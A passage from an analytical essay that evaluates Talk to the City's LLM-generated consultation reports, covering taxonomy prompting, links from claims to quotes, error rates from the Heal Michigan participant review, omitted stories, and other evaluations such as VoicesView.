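Turan and McKenzie's general remedy is to run the taxonomy step, read the result, and add instructions to the prompt about which topics to merge or rename. In early versions of the Assembly report, most topic titles contained "AI", which was redundant in a report about AI. Turan had met the same problem in the internal version, where the labelling prompt included questions about both what a cluster was about and how it differed from the others. They write that revising the prompt "consistently generated clear reports", though they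 give no figures. Whoever revises the prompt must know the material well enough to tell a redundant topic from an unusual one, and has considerable influence over how everyone else sees the results.

### Text that does not fit in one request

Rewriting the prompt does not help when the text is too long for the model to read at once. Martin and Venugopal (2026) faced this problem in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, which covers over 25,000 city council meetings in California. Their method also writes the topics first, though they did not use Talk to the City. They had a language model divide the meetings into about 320,000 issues, and even the summaries of those issues were too long for one context window.

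They shuffled the summaries at random and split them into eight chunks. For each chunk, the model listed five to ten recurring topics, with descriptions and examples. Given a second prompt, the model combined the eight lists into a taxonomy of ten topics, then assigned every issue to one of them. Without the shuffling, each chunk could have contained only a few cities, and the lists might have reflected local controversies and been harder to combine.

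This solves the problem of length, but it probably makes rare subjects even easier to miss. A subject has to be common enough to appear on the list for at least one chunk, and then has to remain when the topics are reduced to ten. The smallest topic in Martin and Venugopal's final taxonomy, public health, covered 11,446 issues, or 3.8% of the total. A concern that came up in a few hundred issues across the state would have had to share a heading with something larger.

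## How the report links summaries to quotes, and how accurate it was

Each claim in a Talk to the City report comes with the quotes it is based on, so readers can check whether the model has filed a comment under the wrong heading.

### From a heading to the speaker's words

In the night-bus example, a reader who opens "Bus stops" and then "Lighting" finds the claim about lights, with the resident's words attached. In Turbo, readers click a claim or its bubble in the chart to open a panel with the details.

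The language model supplies the headings, the claim and the quote. The rest of the path depends on the spreadsheet. GainForest's *deepgov-ndi-tttc*, a copy of AOI's code with installation instructions, lists five fields for each row.

| Field | Content | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique label for the row | Tell one comment from another |
| comment | The text itself | Read the quote |
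| interview (optional) | The participant's name | See who is speaking |
| video (optional) | A link to a video on Vimeo | Open the recording |
| timestamp (optional) | A time in the video | Go to the right moment |

Each row has only one timestamp, so whoever prepares an interview has to cut the transcript into short passages. If a 40-minute interview filled a single row, every claim from it would link to the same moment.

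A language model can also change a word while copying a passage. When quotes are meant to be exact, anyone can easily detect such a change by searching for the quote in the original. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a pipeline that ties every extracted item to a verbatim quote. The pipeline processed the 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. Turan and McKenzie also call their quotes verbatim, but they do not describe an automatic check.

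Quotes from interviews are only as accurate as the transcripts. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which speech recognition made substantially more errors with Black speakers than with White ones. Such programs can also produce words that nobody spoke. These errors matter for Heal Michigan, AOI's best-known report, because everyone interviewed for it was African American, according to what Turan told Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. A link to the video lets readers hear what the person said and their tone of voice, which Tang pointed out is often the only sign of sarcasm.

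### Variants of the report

One early report mapped opinions that AOI and a partner project, Recursive Public, had gathered about priorities in AI deployment. The data came from Polis, where participants had already voted on the statements, so readers could filter the map by level of consensus. Turan wanted a similar filter for data without votes, but acknowledged that having an AI estimate the consensus would compromise the human input.

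Another report covered a Taiwanese consultation on generative AI, run by Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project. According to the AI Objectives Institute, people could read the report in English or Mandarin. Anyone who reads only one of the two languages has to trust the translation as well as the summary.

Turan describes the chat in the internal version without mentioning any links from the model's answers to particular comments, so the chat was probably harder to check than an ordinary report.

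People can download all the data behind a report as a JSON file and analyse it themselves, for example to count how many people raised a topic or to draw their own charts. Tang cared more about this access than about the chat, because other developers could then build a chat from the exported clusters.

Turbo also had an optional feedback button that let readers label a claim as miscategorised, inaccurate or not belonging to the dataset. According to the AI Objectives Institute's documentation, only the last label worked, and it hid the claim the next time the report loaded. If it hid the claim for everyone, a single reader could remove an opinion they disliked.

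### What a quote can prove

Turan and McKenzie argue that reports are most transparent when they link directly to the source material. They see this transparency, together with human oversight, as a way to reduce the risks of using language models for this work. The argument is sound but limited. Links let a reader who doubts a claim look at the evidence in seconds, which an ordinary summary does not allow.

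An accurate quote shows that somebody said those words, but the claim above it may still be an unfair paraphrase. Suppose a resident writes, "I used to think we needed more buses, but they run empty." Quoting only "we needed more buses" would be accurate word for word but would support the opposite of the resident's view. Readers would need the whole comment to notice the mistake. The quotes under the Taiwanese claim about hospital visits were long enough for readers to see the mismatch.

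A quote also does not show that an opinion is common. A claim with one quote may represent only the person quoted, or several hundred others may agree but not have mentioned the subject. If the model has left something out, the reader has no claim to click on.

Links also help only if readers use them. At half a minute per claim, checking the 529 claims in Heal Michigan would take almost four and a half hours, more than half the length of the original interviews. Most readers will check a few claims and trust the rest, so the overall error rate still matters.

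### Twelve people check their own claims

AOI produced Heal Michigan with Silent Cry, a non-profit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families. Twelve people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison, gave about eight hours of video interviews on problems in their community and possible solutions. Turan said the report reached members of Congress.

The interviews took place on Google Meet between 8 July and 7 August 2023, according to *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, nishio's machine-translated summary of AOI's case study. The team transcribed them, removed filler words and the interviewer's remarks, and uploaded the edited videos to Vimeo. Cutting the questions makes the clips shorter, but viewers can't tell whether a question was leading. Participants agreed to have their names and interviews online, and separately consented to the team sending anonymised transcripts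 to OpenAI's servers.

Because this was an early demonstration with a marginalised group, AOI asked the participants to review the claims. Each person could flag a claim from their interview as inaccurate or miscategorised, or ask AOI to remove it. The team examined each flagged claim and either deleted it or edited it and asked for approval again. Turan and McKenzie give the result for each participant.

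| Participant | Claims | Removed | Inaccurate | Miscategorised | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7.89% |
| 2 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13.51% |
| 4 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8.82% |
| 5 | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.63% |
| 6 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.50% |
| 7 | 79 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10.13% |
| 8 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
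| 11 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 529 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 4.91% |

Turan and McKenzie call the 4.91% an error rate, but the removals it counts include duplicates and other requests, and someone might ask for a removal because they regret a remark that the model summarised correctly. Only seven claims, or 1.3%, were faulty summaries. Adding the four miscategorised claims raises the share to 2.1%.

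They also give a "revised" error rate of 2.84%, which is the 15 deleted claims divided by the original 529. This is not the error rate of the published report, since AOI had deleted those 15 claims and corrected the other 11.

The true rate may have been higher. Half the participants flagged nothing in 225 claims, while the other half flagged 26 out of 304, or 8.6%. The first group may have had better summaries or read them less carefully. People checking claims from their own interviews would also have missed a claim that repeated someone else's.

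This may partly explain why the AI Objectives Institute's process card gives a less favourable estimate, of up to 10% redundant or miscategorised claims. That estimate covers several reports and doesn't count inaccurate summaries, so it can't simply be added to the Michigan figure or replace it.

Turan and McKenzie found no invented claims in the Michigan review, which is encouraging because invention is the best-known failing of language models. But they also cite the 5% error rate as a general figure for summarising long or large discussions, and 12 interviews from one state are too few to support that. According to the process card, the model also used words that went against the community's norms, such as "convict". The categories do not capture this problem well, because a claim can have the right meaning and still be one that the speaker would never have made.

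### The story that the report left out

The review could not measure omissions, because participants checked the claims the model had extracted and none of the three categories was for something missing.

One known omission is a woman's story of leaving prison and failing to find housing although she had done everything right. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. She repaired it over the years, and eventually the owner signed it over to her. The report included the need for better access to housing, but no version included her story among the supporting quotes.

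Turan and McKenzie say that GPT-4 was better at finding general themes than at picking out stories that humanise an issue. This weakens the report because readers go to the quotes to learn what is particular to a consultation, and a statement like "There needs to be better access to housing" could come from almost any consultation. AOI planned to collect prompt templates that would help the model capture humanising stories, but someone still has to decide in advance what kind of story is interesting.

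The model also left specialist terms unexplained. Readers outside the community might not know that "prison gerrymandering" means counting prisoners as residents of the district where they are held, or that "good time credits" shorten a sentence for good behaviour. Turan and McKenzie suggest having people who know the subject write extra material. They had tried automatic explanations but wanted to wait for more reliable AI services.

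*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that language models tend to under-represent minority opinions when they summarize deliberations. The study used 4,500 annotations that assess summaries from individual people's perspectives. Its result may not fully apply to Talk to the City, because it tested summaries rather than lists of claims, and a long list has more room for unusual views. Talk to the City could be tested in a similar way by asking each participant whether the report includes what they most wanted to say.

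### Counting claims and counting people

Topics with the most claims come first, so readers may mistake the order for a ranking of what people care about. The Michigan participants contributed between 30 and 79 claims each, and participants 1 and 7, a sixth of the group, produced 29% of the claims. If one of them had made 20 separate points about digital literacy while ten others each made one about housing, digital literacy would have ranked higher.

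Deduplication can distort the order of topics further. If the program counts a merged claim once, ten people making the same suggestion add only one claim to a topic, so that topic would rank below one where a single person made ten different suggestions.

The remedy is to count people, and according to the process card, reports show how many respondents discuss each topic. This is the better figure for judging how widespread a concern is. It requires a spreadsheet that names the speakers, because each id belongs to a row and the program can't otherwise tell whether two comments came from the same person. The installation instructions also include a Google Sheets setting that allows one submission per email address, which should stop the simplest kind of repeat entry. Even a correct count of people leaves out those who agree but didn't raise the subject.

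### Votes without reasons

The Mina Foundation's trial combined free text with votes, which avoids part of this problem. Members assessed governance suggestions from the foundation's board. The report showed how they had voted, separated positive from negative reactions, and covered six areas relevant to the decision.

Fewer than half of the members responded, and many voted without giving a reason. The report had fewer topics and much less support for each subtopic than other reports with a similar number of respondents. Even when people gave reasons, the short quotes often left those reasons out.

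This would matter in the full process the foundation was planning. A nearly unanimous vote would pass or reject a proposal, but a mixed vote would send it back to a committee of experts for revision. The committee would need to know what the opponents wanted to change. A longer quote could help, but only if the member had written down their reasons.

Turan and McKenzie attribute the thin answers to weak incentives. The people interviewed in Michigan knew that their words might influence policies that affected their lives, and discussion in the Taiwanese workshops encouraged people to say more. Mina's members were answering a bot on the chat service Discord. Turan and McKenzie suggest using a chatbot that asks follow-up questions, and AOI was developing one. Turan and McKenzie kept the Mina report confidential, so outsiders cannot check their assessment of it.

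### Later evaluations and public reactions

AOI does not appear to have published the results of its comparison with older methods, or a new error count for T3C. The Michigan figures come from GPT-4 models that are now far behind the best available. T3C probably makes fewer mistakes with a current model, though it is harder to guess whether it would keep the story of the abandoned house.

After the AI Assembly, AOI and Taiwan's digital ministry interviewed several users who knew other online deliberation tools. The users agreed that Talk to the City gave them a better understanding of context and nuance. Viewers of Heal Michigan said the video clips helped them more than the same passages in writing. These are impressions from small groups, and neither exercise tested whether readers had understood the participants correctly.

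The British government has evaluated its own tool more thoroughly. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT Evaluation* compares the tool's results with human benchmarks and describes their quality as comparable to that of human experts. Officials have used the tool on live consultations with 200,000 responses in total, and estimate that it saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. The result shows that language models can do this kind of work well, but it is weak evidence of how well Talk to the City does it, because Talk to the City uses different prompts and steps.

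In autumn 2026, Yan and colleagues studied how people react to summaries that cite public comments. Their tool, VoicesView, finds ten comments on an issue from city council meetings and has a Gemini model summarise them. Every claim in the summary has a citation that opens the full comment and the recording at the right moment. The 72 participants, from Seattle and Ann Arbor, Michigan, answered a survey, used the tool for a median of about seven minutes, and received a second survey two days later.

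| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that their own voice is heard in local government | 28% | 46% |
| Agreed that speakers at meetings advocate for issues they care about | 49% | 62% |
| Agreed that speakers can influence the council | 49% | 51% |
| Knew their city's rule on public comments | 53% | 74% |

The first two increases suggest that reading other residents' words can make people feel better represented. Yan and colleagues expected no change in the third measure, since VoicesView does not show how the council voted. The improvement in knowledge is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first survey showed participants the correct rule right after they answered.

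The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the citations made a difference. For the four suggested issues, the citations led to real comments, but the researchers had chosen the comments themselves and tried to balance opposing views, so the balance of opinion on the page was their choice.

A separate test of the retrieval system showed that a language model's estimate of how common an opinion is should be treated with caution. Yan and colleagues asked models what percentage of comments concerned a given topic. Even with the correct figure in the prompt, the answers were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points. On contested topics such as policing, one small model sometimes replaced the correct figure with a different one.

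When asked what they wanted from such a tool, 23 participants mentioned information on local issues and 15 mentioned accuracy or good sources. Another 14 wanted to know what the council had decided or done in response. Ten had concerns about AI or set conditions for its use, including one who asked for language that was not "politically twisted". Another wanted to know which credible sources the speakers were citing. Readers can't learn that from a link to the original comment, because an accurately quoted resident may still be wrong.
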